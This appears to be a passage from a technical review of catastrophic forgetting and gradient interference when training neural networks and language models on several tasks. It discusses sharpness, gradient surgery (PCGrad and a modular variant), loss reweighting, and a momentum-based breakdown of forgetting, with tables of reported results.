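The bound assumes that the whole displacement lies along the sharpest direction. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes less likely as the number of dimensions grows. The updates that Peng and colleagues measured favoured sharp directions but still lay mostly outside them. Sharpness can still be a useful indicator if the settings that lower the largest eigenvalue also lower the others. That would fit the measurements above, in which forgetting increased four- to eightfold as sharpness increased 3.5-fold.

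Distance had a weaker effect on forgetting than the formula implies. Moving about 2.4 times as far should multiply forgetting by 5.7 if the curvature stays the same, but it rose only threefold after stable training on the old task and 1.6-fold after plastic training. The extra movement may have been in flatter directions, or the loss may have levelled off far from the minimum. If the quadratic approximation fails over such distances, the formula isn't a guaranteed upper limit.

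The quantity in the bound still correlated strongly with forgetting across many training settings with similar accuracy on the second task. It is more useful for roughly comparing training regimes than for estimating how much a model will forget.

### Straight paths of low loss

Joint training finds solutions that work for both tasks, so comparing it with sequential training can show which changes to the weights are harmless. In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020), Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues trained a network on one task and made two copies. They trained one copy on the second task alone and the other on both tasks together, then measured the loss at points along the straight lines between the three solutions.

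The first task's loss stayed low along the straight line from the first solution to the joint one, and the second task's loss stayed low along the line from the sequential solution to the joint one. Only the line from the first solution to the sequential one crossed into high loss for the first task. *Linear mode connectivity* means that a straight low-loss path exists between two solutions. Its presence here implies that a good solution for both tasks lay in the same basin as the first solution, but sequential training did not reach it.

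The joint solution forgot far less than the sequential one even though it was farther from the first solution, so distance alone would wrongly predict that it forgot more. On Rotated MNIST, after five passes through each task's data, direction explained the difference. The displacement from the first solution to the sequential one lay largely within the space spanned by the old loss's 50 sharpest directions, while the displacement to the joint solution was nearly perpendicular to all of them.

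This explanation failed after 20 passes, when both displacements were nearly perpendicular to those 50 directions but the sequential solution still showed forgetting. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the curvature changed along the way, so low curvature at the start was not enough to protect the old task. Alternatively, many smaller eigenvalues outside the top 50 may have added up over a long move. In either case, checking only the sharpest directions at the old minimum would not have revealed the forgetting.

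The straight paths also depend on the setup. When joint training started from a different random initialisation, they disappeared on CIFAR-100 but remained on MNIST. Adding heavy noise to the second task's images or randomising its labels also removed the paths.

The team turned the finding into a training method that uses a few stored examples to keep the loss low along these linear paths. Over 20 tasks, it reached 82.3% accuracy on Rotated MNIST and 63.3% on Split CIFAR-100, both higher than with the stable regime alone. Ordinary replay seems to have a similar effect, since *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) found that replay's solutions stay in the first task's low-loss region.

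### Lazy training, feature learning and sharpness

Graldi and colleagues also measured sharpness when they compared lazy and rich (or *feature-learning*) training. They controlled how much the features change by dividing the network's output by a factor proportional to a setting γ₀. When γ₀ is near zero, the output is so sensitive to the features that the network can fit a task while barely changing them. Fitting a task with γ₀ at 1 requires much larger changes.

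Across widths and values of γ₀, networks with higher sharpness forgot more, even though the feature-learning networks move too far for the quadratic approximation to be reliable. This sharpness differs from the one in the bound. Graldi and colleagues measured it after each task on the combined loss of the tasks seen so far, and rescaled it to allow for the higher learning rates that go with larger γ₀. A network that has already left the old tasks' minima may show high curvature as a result of forgetting, so the correlation doesn't establish that sharpness caused the forgetting.

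The average curvature of the combined loss is a further problem for the bound. It was small and positive at low γ₀ but became negative when γ₀ reached about 0.2, most strongly in wide networks. Where it was negative, the network was not at a minimum of the combined loss, so an argument that assumes a minimum doesn't apply to that loss.

Intervening on sharpness gives more direct evidence. *C-Flat++* (2025) describes a training method that seeks flat regions. On CIFAR-100, the method lowered the largest eigenvalue from 21.1 to 6.3 after 150 passes and improved performance across the task sequence. The method changes more than one eigenvalue, so the result supports training for flatness in general but doesn't show that the largest eigenvalue is what matters.

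When Graldi and colleagues gave each task 40 classes of photographs instead of two, forgetting fell again at high γ₀, so more feature learning did not always mean more forgetting. The features learned on the first task were useful for the later ones and hardly changed afterwards, and wider networks now forgot less. The researchers call this a "pretraining effect". Fine-tuning a language model after broad pretraining is probably closer to this case than to learning two classes at a time from scratch, although their experiments included no language models.

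## Training on several domains at once, and conflicting gradients

Joint training keeps the data from every domain available, so each update can account for every domain's loss. The simplest method adds the domains' gradients and steps in the opposite direction of the sum. The domains can still interfere with each other, because a step that lowers the total loss can raise the loss on one domain.

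At a minimum of the total loss, the gradients of two domains sum to zero. Either both are zero, so the same parameters suit both domains, or they have equal length and opposite directions. A gradient alignment of −1 at the end of joint training may therefore mean only that the parameters are a compromise between the two domains.

### Gradient surgery

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed changing the gradients before adding them. Their method, PCGrad (for "projecting conflicting gradients"), works as follows for two domains:

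1. Compute each domain's gradient and the inner product of the two.
2. If the inner product is zero or positive, leave both gradients alone.
3. If it is negative, subtract from each gradient its component along the other. The first gradient g₁ becomes g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂, and likewise for the second.
4. Add the results and pass the sum to the optimizer.

If two domains have gradients (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5), the gradients conflict because their inner product is −0.5. Gradient surgery uses projection to remove each gradient's component along the other, which turns the first into (0.5, 0.5) and the second into (0, 0.5). Their sum is then (0.5, 1.0), compared with (0.5, 0.5) without surgery.

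For a small learning rate η, both updates lower the first domain's loss by 0.5η. The plain sum leaves the second domain's loss unchanged, while PCGrad lowers it by 0.25η. Part of this gain comes from a longer step, since the PCGrad vector has length 1.12 and the plain sum has length 0.71. Per unit of distance, the plain sum lowers the total loss slightly faster because it follows the total loss's steepest descent.

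If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both projections are zero and PCGrad stops. Yu and colleagues proved that on convex losses, with small enough steps, PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the total loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They expect the noise in small batches to make exact opposition rare.

### When conflict does harm

Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients do serious harm when they also differ greatly in size and the curvature is high. The larger gradient then determines most of the step, and the curvature makes the step turn out worse for both domains than one would predict from the slopes. The paper doesn't claim that conflict is harmful on its own, since following the summed gradient should still lower the total loss.

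Suppose the model has one parameter, the gradients are 10 and −1, and each loss has curvature 20. With a learning rate of 0.05, the plain update moves the parameter by −0.45. Based on the slopes alone, the two losses would change by −4.5 and +0.45. The curvature term adds about 2.0 to each, so the first loss falls by about 2.5, the second rises by the same amount, and the total stays the same.

Their main theorem gives sufficient conditions for a PCGrad update to reach a total loss no higher than the plain update would:

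- The gradients conflict strongly enough for their difference in size. Equally long gradients must be exactly opposite, but if one is ten times as long as the other, a cosine of −0.2 is enough.
- The total loss curves steeply along the summed gradient.
- The learning rate is large, at least 2 divided by that curvature.

The last condition is very restrictive. On a quadratic surface, a plain step that large does not lower the total loss. The example above is exactly at this boundary, with a total curvature of 40 and a learning rate of 0.05. The theorem therefore covers cases where plain training overshoots and a smaller learning rate would also help.

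The experimental evidence was stronger. On sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, agents trained with PCGrad learned all 10 and about 70% of the 50, while agents trained jointly without it learned less than half of either set. Separately trained agents eventually did as well, but needed about 2 million more samples for the 10 tasks and 15 million more for the 50. Yu and colleagues also followed two of the tasks for 100 updates. Curvature stayed positive and increased, and most of the conflicting updates met the theorem's first condition until the agent began to learn the second task. These results fit their explanation, but don't separate the effect of conflicting gradients from that of unequal gradient sizes.

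### The weighted-sum objection

The PCGrad result in the example, (0.5, 1.0), equals 1.5 times the first gradient plus 2 times the second, so a sum of the two losses with those weights would have produced the same update. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, proved that every PCGrad update is a reweighting of this kind. When two domains conflict, each gradient's weight exceeds 1 by the absolute value of the cosine between the two gradients, multiplied by the other gradient's length and divided by its own. The shorter gradient therefore gets the larger increase.

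Kurin and colleagues then compared PCGrad and several related methods with a plain, equally weighted sum of the task losses. They used three image benchmarks and the same robot tasks, and gave every method standard aids such as dropout, weight penalties and early stopping. No method consistently beat the plain sum. On the 10 robot tasks, plain training matched PCGrad when given better reward normalisation and a larger store of past experience. On 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly but not significantly higher, and a run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for plain training. Kurin and colleagues suggest that gradient surgery helps mainly by reducing overfitting, which methods that need less computation can also do.

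Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues tested the objection on language in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022). They trained translation models of about 120 million parameters from English into French and Chinese, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect on the expected loss as changing the loss weights. The resulting models formed a tradeoff curve between the two languages, and the models trained with PCGrad and its competitors all fell on that curve. In most runs, the loss weights that these methods assigned barely changed during training.

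Weak baselines may explain many of the gains in earlier papers. Xin and colleagues found that results varied six to seven times as much across just three learning rates as across random seeds. Computing separate gradients also cut training speed by more than half. Using the extra computation for a deeper model instead, at about the same reduced speed, gave better results on both languages.

Minimizing a weighted sum of task losses can't reach every good compromise between the tasks. Suppose a model can reach only three pairs of losses: (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third is a compromise that neither of the others beats on both tasks. But if the weights add up to 1, its weighted average is always 0.6, while one of the other two always averages 0.5 or less, so no choice of weights selects the compromise. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*,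 proved that this kind of gap occurs in two-layer linear networks with fewer hidden units than tasks. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, one solution is best for every task, and minimizing the weighted sum finds it with any positive weights. A model with billions of trainable parameters and a few thousand training examples is probably closer to the second case, although a small adapter may not be.

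Recent work on language models gives the objection some support. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) kept the pretraining mixture and the number of tokens fixed and raised only the weight on the mathematics loss. A suitable weight improved scores on both general knowledge (MMLU) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). A badly chosen weight can therefore hurt two domains at once, and correcting it doesn't require gradient surgery. Gradient size is a poor guide to the right weight. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025), sampling more from tasks with large gradients lowered average performance.

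In *Finetune Once*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried another way of combining gradients, on models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. They computed an average gradient on general data once, stored it, and added a shrinking multiple of it to every update on finance, medicine or law. Their full method scored 5.8% higher than mixing general and domain data, on a measure that combines domain and general performance. However, they chose the baseline's mixing ratio from three options based only on domain performance. Their method also used a very low learning rate, which limits forgetting by itself, so the gain can't be credited to the stored gradient.

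### Reinforcement learning on chat and mathematics

The most direct test of gradient surgery on language models is by Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt. Training made responses with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, giving more weight to responses further from the average.

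The base models were Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training data were 8,523 mathematics problems and 7,544 real chat prompts. A mathematics answer received a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, and a separate model trained to score responses gave the rewards for chat. Each run made two passes through each domain's data.

Training on one domain after the other caused forgetting in both orders, but chat lost more than mathematics. Qwen scored 47.9 on chat after chat training alone and 41.0 after further training on mathematics. In the opposite order, its mathematics score fell only from 61.3 to 60.0. Training on mathematics first also limited what the model learned from chat training, after which it scored only 38.3 on chat, nearly ten points less than with chat training alone. Cai and colleagues attribute this to mathematics training narrowing the range of responses the model produces,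 which leaves less variety for chat training to select from. Because the model generates its own training data, this narrowing changes the data, and comparing gradients at a single point would not detect the change.

When Cai and colleagues mixed the domains in every batch, the gradients for chat and mathematics often conflicted and also differed in length. They plot the cosine between the two gradients over training but don't give an overall rate of conflict. A rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because if the true cosine is close to zero, noise alone makes about half of the measurements negative.

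In reinforcement learning, the cosine similarity between different tasks' gradients should be small if, as *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) assumes, every response's gradient is the sum of a direction common to all tasks and a part of its own. Supervised fine-tuning averages these gradients, so the common direction remains and different tasks' gradients align. In reinforcement learning, the weights on the responses to a prompt add up to zero, so the common part cancels. With two responses weighted +1 and −1, for example, only the difference between their individual parts remains.

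Two domains' gradients can conflict in parts of a model even when their cosine over the whole model is near zero. If their inner product is +3 in one layer and −3 in another, it is zero overall and PCGrad does nothing. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) found this pattern in joint reinforcement learning on mathematics and question answering. The cosine for the full model stayed near zero, while the gradients consistently conflicted in some modules and consistently agreed in others.

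Cai and colleagues' *Modular Gradient Surgery* applies PCGrad separately to each module, such as a layer's attention block or feed-forward (MLP) block, so a conflict in one module doesn't change the updates to the others. The table compares it with the alternatives. The last column for each model is the average over 11 benchmarks, which also cover instruction following and general knowledge.

| Training | Qwen maths | Qwen chat | Qwen overall | Llama maths | Llama chat | Llama overall |
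|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 | 42.4 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 18.9 |
| Maths, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 39.7 | 32.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 |
| Chat, then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 | 21.5 |
| Plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| Whole-model surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |

Modular surgery beat plain mixing by 4.5 points on Qwen and 4.3 on Llama. Most of the improvement was outside mathematics; in mathematics, Qwen gained about a point and Llama lost slightly. One chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, accounts for 3.0 of Qwen's 4.5 points. Qwen scored 26.2 on it with plain mixing and 59.3 with modular surgery, close to the 57.2 it scored after training on chat alone.

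Cai and colleagues tested which modules mattered by leaving one type at a time out of the surgery. Leaving out any of the three types lowered chat scores, and leaving out attention or layer normalisation also lowered mathematics scores. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals between blocks, has the fewest parameters of the three, but leaving it out lowered both scores sharply. These tests show where surgery helps, which isn't necessarily where the gradients conflict most.

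The evidence for applying gradient surgery module by module is weaker than the evidence for using it at all. Applying PCGrad to the whole model gave 3.8 of the 4.5 points gained on Qwen and 4.2 of the 4.3 on Llama, and the remaining 0.7 and 0.1 could be noise. With instruction following as a third training domain, modular surgery beat whole-model surgery by 2.3 points on Llama and 2.0 on Qwen. But on Qwen, modular surgery then beat plain mixing by only 0.4 points (45.0 against 44.6).

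The weighted-sum objection also applies to these results. With two domains, whole-model surgery reweights the two losses at every update, so reweighting alone could achieve most of the gain. Modular surgery can weight the losses differently in different modules, which no single pair of loss weights can reproduce, but this added little in the two-domain experiment. Cai and colleagues compared three mixtures on Qwen, with mathematics making up 10%, 50% or 90% of the data. They did not tune the loss weights or trace a full tradeoff curve, as Xin and colleagues had done. A better-tuned weighted sum might have matched surgery, but nobody seems to have tested this on these models.

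A longer sequential run also came close to modular surgery, though it used more training. After four passes through the chat data and then two through mathematics, Qwen scored 61.6 on mathematics and 47.2 on chat, compared with 60.0 and 50.6 for modular surgery. Surgery took only about 163 seconds of a 30-hour run, much of which went to generating and scoring responses, so the old objection that it is too slow does not apply here.

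### Code and biomedical text in a shared adapter

In *Routing Is Not Enough*, Chowdhury, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) report an apparent case of interference between domains with unrelated gradients. If conflict were the main cause of interference, such domains should do each other little harm. They studied *mixture-of-experts* models, in which some layers contain many alternative blocks ("experts") and a router sends each token to only a few of them. They attached low-rank adapters to the experts and fine-tuned on Python code, alone or mixed with biomedical text or mathematics.

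Adding biomedical text made Phi-tiny-MoE much worse at code, even though the router mostly sent the two domains to different experts. The model has 16 experts per layer, and the number that both domains used, divided by the number that either used, averaged about 0.056. The adapter gradients of the two domains had a mean cosine of −0.002. The table shows *perplexity* (the exponential of the average loss per token) on held-out code, so lower is better.

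| Model and added domain | Code only | 20% added domain | 50% added domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-tiny-MoE, biomedical | 392 | 613 | 1,075 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, biomedical | 50.5 | 61.2 | 110.1 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, mathematics | 28.3 | 32.0 | 40.8 |

Chowdhury and colleagues argue that the rise occurs because two domains with nearly perpendicular gradients compete for the few directions in which the adapter can change a layer's output. Their remedy, SpawnLoRA, adds separate small adapters within an expert when the first adapter stops changing and the two domains' losses remain far apart. Each new adapter has a gate that sets how much it contributes for a given input.

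Perpendicular gradients don't by themselves imply competition. By the second-order expansion, a small biomedical step perpendicular to the code gradient leaves the code loss unchanged to first order. Near-zero cosines are also common between unrelated domains. *TFGN* (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.005 between Python and biomedical text, and 0.418 between Python and JavaScript, in a model designed to avoid forgetting. *ACLArena* (2026) reports cosines of at most 0.004 in absolute value between the weight changes from four successive stages of reinforcement learning, each on a different domain. Two random directions among the Phi adapter's 1.6 million parameters would typically have a cosine of about 0.001. The low routing overlap doesn't imply competition either, because domains that use different experts train different adapters, which makes their gradients perpendicular and leaves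 few shared adapters to compete over.

Curvature could still cause competition between the domains. An adapter multiplies two trained matrices, so when biomedical text changes one matrix, it also changes the effect of the other on code. If the code loss curves upward along the biomedical updates and these keep pointing the same way, ten steps do about a hundred times as much damage as one. Biomedical training would then harm code performance even though the gradients did not conflict at first. The same may happen when harmless fine-tuning data weakens a model's safety training. But Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure curvature.

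Their appendix suggests a more ordinary explanation for OLMoE. In one expert, after 1,500 steps on the equal mixture, the cosine between the code and biomedical gradients was −0.42, and the biomedical gradient was about five times as long (2.13 against 0.43). The gradients therefore conflict and differ in size, as Yu and colleagues' condition requires. A small step of plain gradient descent using the sum of these two gradients would raise the code loss, though the Adam-type optimizer they used could change that. So the near-zero cosine from Phi doesn't hold for OLMoE. Alignment can also change during training. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that gradients in small GPT-2 models cluster by domain early in pretraining and overlap later.

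Some of the damage came from training on less code. A run with 50% biomedical text contains less code than the code-only run, so it would do worse on code even if the biomedical text had no effect. Chowdhury and colleagues report a control for this only for code and mathematics on OLMoE, where perplexity was 28.5 with the full amount of code, 35.4 with the reduced amount and nothing else, and 40.5 with mathematics added. Less code therefore explains about 58% of the rise, and the remaining 5.1 points are consistent with interference. Without the same control for biomedical text, it isn't clear how much interference contributed to the much larger rise on Phi.

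The results with SpawnLoRA do not establish the mechanism either. On Phi with 20% biomedical text, it reached a code perplexity of 618, slightly worse than the 613 of an ordinary adapter. It appears to reduce the damage from mixing only because its perplexity after training on code alone was also higher, at 426 instead of 392. On OLMoE, however, it lowered perplexity on the equal biomedical mixture from 110 to 80.

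To test whether SpawnLoRA just benefits from having more parameters, Chowdhury and colleagues raised the rank of an ordinary OLMoE adapter from 16 to 17, which added about as many parameters as SpawnLoRA does. On the mathematics mixtures, this removed only 2% to 6% of the damage, while SpawnLoRA removed 44% to 83%. But the control spread the extra rank over all 64 experts, whereas SpawnLoRA put up to ten new rank-8 adapters into a single expert. SpawnLoRA's advantage could therefore come from separating the domains or from adding much more capacity where it was needed. Giving that one expert a larger shared adapter would help distinguish these explanations.

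## Two text tasks in sequence, followed update by update

When a model learns two domains in turn, its loss on the old domain depends on where the new domain's updates move the parameters. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson, 2026) measured this effect one update at a time in three small language models (Pythia-410M, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen3-0.6B). Each model first learned to label the sentiment of short texts over 600 updates, then to sort news articles by topic over 128 updates. The models answered with a single token in both tasks.

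The team ran each model with three random seeds on each of two sets of topic labels, for 18 runs in total. The "shared" set overlapped with the tokens used as sentiment labels, and the "disjoint" set did not.

### Confusion and leakage

A model can lose an old answer in two ways. It can shift probability from the correct sentiment label to the wrong one, or it can shift probability away from both labels to other tokens. Let M be the total probability of the two sentiment labels (the *answer mass*) and s the correct label's share of it. The probability of the correct label is M × s, so its loss splits exactly into two parts:

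−ln(M × s) = −ln s − ln M

The first part, −ln s, is *confusion* among the old answers. The second, −ln M, is *leakage* of probability to other tokens.

Suppose the answer mass falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while the correct share rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Confusion falls from 0.51 to 0.22 nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms), and leakage rises from 0.11 to 2.30. The total loss roughly quadruples, even though the correct label is now more probable relative to the wrong one.

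Most of the real runs followed this pattern. Leakage rose in all 18, and confusion fell in 16. The table shows the average change in old-task loss over three seeds, in nats.

| Model | Topic labels | Confusion | Leakage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Disjoint | −0.41 | +5.37 | +4.96 |
| Pythia | Shared | +0.34 | +0.65 | +1.00 |
| SmolLM2 | Disjoint | −0.27 | +1.35 | +1.08 |
| SmolLM2 | Shared | −0.21 | +0.27 | +0.06 |
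| Qwen3 | Disjoint | −0.48 | +7.14 | +6.65 |
| Qwen3 | Shared | −0.49 | +2.06 | +1.58 |

In the three Pythia runs with disjoint labels, sentiment accuracy fell from 84–88% to zero because the model always ranked some other token above both sentiment labels. When limited to those two labels, the model was still right 63%, 78% and 81% of the time.

In Ruscio and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the restricted choice fell in 11 of the 12 Pythia and SmolLM2 runs. This is evidence against their interpretation of the fall in confusion as better discrimination between the old answers. Confusion can fall without accuracy improving because confusion also depends on confidence. If the correct label's share on one text rises from 0.01 to 0.3, confusion falls from 4.6 to 1.2 nats, but the answer is still wrong. Training on topics may mainly have made the models less confident in their mistakes about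 sentiment.

Disjoint labels produced more leakage than shared ones in all nine pairs of runs. This could be because topic training raises the probability of the topic labels and lowers that of other tokens. With shared labels, some of the added probability would go to the old answers. However, the task instructions changed along with the labels, and one of three separate SmolLM2 pairs showed the opposite result.

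### Stored history and the current gradient

All 18 runs used the Adam optimizer with a momentum factor of 0.9. At each update, Adam adds 0.9 times its stored average of past gradients to 0.1 times the current gradient, then rescales the sum separately for each parameter. Both terms are rescaled by the same amount, so the displacement splits into a *history* part and a *current* part. The inner product of either part with the old task's leakage gradient gives that part's effect on leakage to first order, and a positive value means the part increases leakage.

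Ruscio and colleagues repeated this calculation at all 128 updates in 13 of the runs, using 32 test texts. In every one of them, the history part raised leakage in total and the current part lowered it. Four of the runs show the range, in nats:

| Run | History | Current gradient | Remainder | Actual change in leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, disjoint | +4.59 | −0.68 | +0.62 | +4.54 |
| Pythia, shared | +0.67 | −1.13 | +0.60 | +0.14 |
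| SmolLM2, disjoint | +1.86 | −0.20 | +0.21 | +1.88 |
| Qwen3, disjoint | +11.18 | −2.71 | +2.06 | +10.54 |

The remainder is the part of the change that the slopes don't account for. It arises mostly because the slope changes during each step, and it was positive in all 13 runs. In the Pythia run with shared labels, the slopes alone predicted a fall in leakage, but leakage rose.

The history part can be divided further by gradient age. Well into training, a factor of 0.9 gives the current gradient 10% of the total weight, gradients from 1 to 4 updates ago 31%, those from 5 to 16 updates ago 42%, and older ones 17%. Gradients at least five updates old raised leakage in all 13 runs, while those from 1 to 4 updates ago lowered it in 12. In the first Pythia run in the table, gradients from 1 to 4 updates ago contributed −0.65 nats, those from 5 to 16 updates ago +3.38, and older ones +1.84.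 Gradients left over from sentiment training added only 0.02, so clearing the optimizer's memory when switching tasks would have made little difference.

Recent gradients protect the old answers and older ones harm them, even though all of them come from the new task. Overshooting could explain this. In a narrow valley of the new task's loss, momentum carries the parameters past the bottom, and the current gradient then pushes them back while older gradients still push them forward. If moving forward makes the old answers less probable, the older gradients will harm those answers and the current one will protect them. Ruscio and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they caution that their measurements don't show that a gradient's age causes the harm.

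They found that changes in the angle between the history vector and the old-task gradient accounted for 77% to 84% of the variation, from one update to the next, in history's effect on the old task's loss. Changes in the two vectors' lengths accounted for the rest.

### Resetting the momentum

To test whether past gradients affect forgetting, the researchers set their stored average to zero partway through topic training. They left the weights, the batch and Adam's per-parameter scaling unchanged, and rescaled the first step after the reset to its original length so that only its direction differed.

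The immediate effect depended on the run. At update 8 of one SmolLM2 run, the ordinary step raised old-task loss by 0.080 nats and the reset step lowered it by 0.036. At the same update in another run, both steps lowered the loss, and the ordinary step lowered it more.

Over longer periods, resets appeared to help. The team started branches at updates 8, 32 and 64 and trained each for 32 more updates. Averaged over the branches, old-task loss ended lower with a reset in all six Adam runs, by 0.127 nats for Pythia and 0.267 for SmolLM2. In Pythia, leakage was 0.227 nats lower with a reset, while confusion was 0.100 nats higher.

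A reset can also change how much the model learns about the new task, so runs with and without a reset should be compared at the same new-task loss. For Pythia, most of the benefit then disappeared. With a reset, old-task loss was 0.026 nats lower when new-task loss was 1.0, and 0.004 nats higher when it was 0.75. The resets show that stored gradients affect forgetting, but clearing those gradients hardly improved Pythia's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting the old one.

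Forgetting doesn't require momentum either. In a separate comparison with three Pythia runs per optimizer, old-task loss rose by an average of 1.63 nats with Adam, 1.16 with Adam without momentum, and 1.00 with plain gradient descent. The runs without momentum learned slightly less of the new task, and the rise in old-task loss varied widely between seeds, so these averages don't show how much momentum adds to forgetting.

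### Curvature within a single update

Ruscio and colleagues also measured how the old task's slope changes along individual updates. They took the parameters before and after an update, computed the gradient at many points on the straight line between them, and added up the slopes. The difference between this total and the prediction from the initial slope is the effect of curvature over the whole step. This method does not assume that the Hessian stays constant.

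In an evenly spread sample of 96 Pythia and SmolLM2 updates, 87 passed the numerical checks for total loss. Of these 87, 19 raised old-task loss by more than 0.05 nats. The initial slope accounted for most of the rise in 17 of the 19, and curvature added at least a quarter of the rise in the other two.

Both exceptions occurred at update 9 with the same Pythia seed, one with each set of labels. With shared labels, the loss rose by 0.139 nats, 0.098 from the slope and 0.041 from curvature. Curvature added 0.082 along the history part and 0.013 along the current part, while the interaction between them removed 0.054. The current gradient therefore also partly protected the old task through curvature.

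Curvature occasionally reverses the effect of an update, so that old-task loss rises when the initial slope predicted a fall. This happened in 4 of 421 large loss increases in a related experiment on 24 runs with eight models. In one OLMo-1B update, the slope predicted a fall of 0.130 nats, but the loss rose by 0.288 nats.

The measurements show that large jumps within single updates are mostly predictable from the gradient at the start of the update. This does not imply that curvature matters little for forgetting over a whole run. Ruscio and colleagues recomputed the old task's gradient before every update, so any slope that curvature had created earlier counted as slope later, as in the two-parameter example near the beginning.

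### Which questions a model forgets

If the slope predicts most of the damage, it should also indicate which individual questions a model will get wrong after training. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested this on five Qwen and LLaMA models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, with four sets of multiple-choice questions. They trained each model on the questions it had answered wrongly and counted how many of the others it then got wrong. (Predictions made before any training are a separate problem, covered in the next section.)

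For each question the model had originally answered correctly, the researchers calculated the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of the training questions. They call this "gradient similarity", although unlike a cosine it also depends on the gradients' lengths. A negative value means that a small training step raises the question's loss. The researchers ranked only the questions with negative values, by magnitude, and called the top third "Sim" and the bottom third "Dissim". The names are misleading, because the "Sim" questions have the gradients that most strongly oppose the training gradient.

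The table shows the percentage of questions forgotten in each group, for general knowledge (MMLU) and medical questions (MedQA).

| Model | MMLU, strongly opposed ("Sim") | MMLU, weakly opposed ("Dissim") | MedQA, strongly opposed ("Sim") | MedQA, weakly opposed ("Dissim") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 48.9 | 1.4 | 62.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen 3B | 37.9 | 0.0 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 36.0 | 0.9 | 46.0 | 1.2 |
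| LLaMA 1B | 58.6 | 0.0 | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA 3B | 33.2 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 11.1 |

The models lost more questions from the strongly opposed group in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, usually by a wide margin. The gradients' directions may not be the only cause. A question that the model answers correctly with little confidence has a long gradient, which makes its inner product large. Even a small disturbance can also change the answer to such a question. The "Sim" group may therefore contain many questions that the model was likely to lose anyway. Grouping questions by cosine, or comparing questions with equal initial confidence, would separate these explanations.

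Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an intervention. They compared the gradients of the old and new questions one parameter at a time and blocked every change that would raise the old questions' loss to first order. With Adam, they checked the actual update, including momentum, which avoids the mismatch between history and current gradient that Ruscio and colleagues found. The model forgot no old questions when the method had access to all of them, but this test is lenient because those same questions determined which parameters to block. The model forgot 10.9% of the old MMLU questions that were not used to choose parameters, compared with 26.0% for ordinary fine-tuning and 14.4% for replay, and it learned at least as many new questions as with either.

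The share of conflicting parameters does little to identify the cause. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was between 48% and 51% on all four datasets, and two unrelated gradients would have opposite signs in about half of their entries by chance. The conflicting parameters mattered because their contributions were larger in magnitude, summing to −1,242 on MMLU, compared with +710 for the others.

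### Erased or only suppressed?

Leakage suggests that a forgotten answer may still be in the model, but that the new task has made other tokens more likely. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan restored lost capabilities by changing the prompt, according to a summary by Palit and colleagues, which would mean that training had not erased those capabilities.

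Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested directly for surviving knowledge. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates. The researchers then briefly retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the tested facts, so a model that had lost them should have failed. Copies taken after the first 150 updates recovered to nearly 100% accuracy, and copies taken at the end of training on the new people recovered to 96%.

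The researchers call this *spurious forgetting* and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task. In a plot of the loss landscape, the first 150 updates steeply lowered the loss on the new task and steeply raised it on the old one. These updates also changed the weights in nearly the same space as the original question-answer training had, which suggests that they undid that training. Later updates changed the weights in a very different space, especially in the bottom layers.

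Methods that protect particular directions or parameters did little to prevent this. Accuracy on the original people was 11% with plain training and 13% with either EWC or a method that removed the harmful direction from the gradients. That direction varied between runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.4, so removing the average direction left much of the damage. Freezing the bottom layers raised accuracy to 44%, and replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%.

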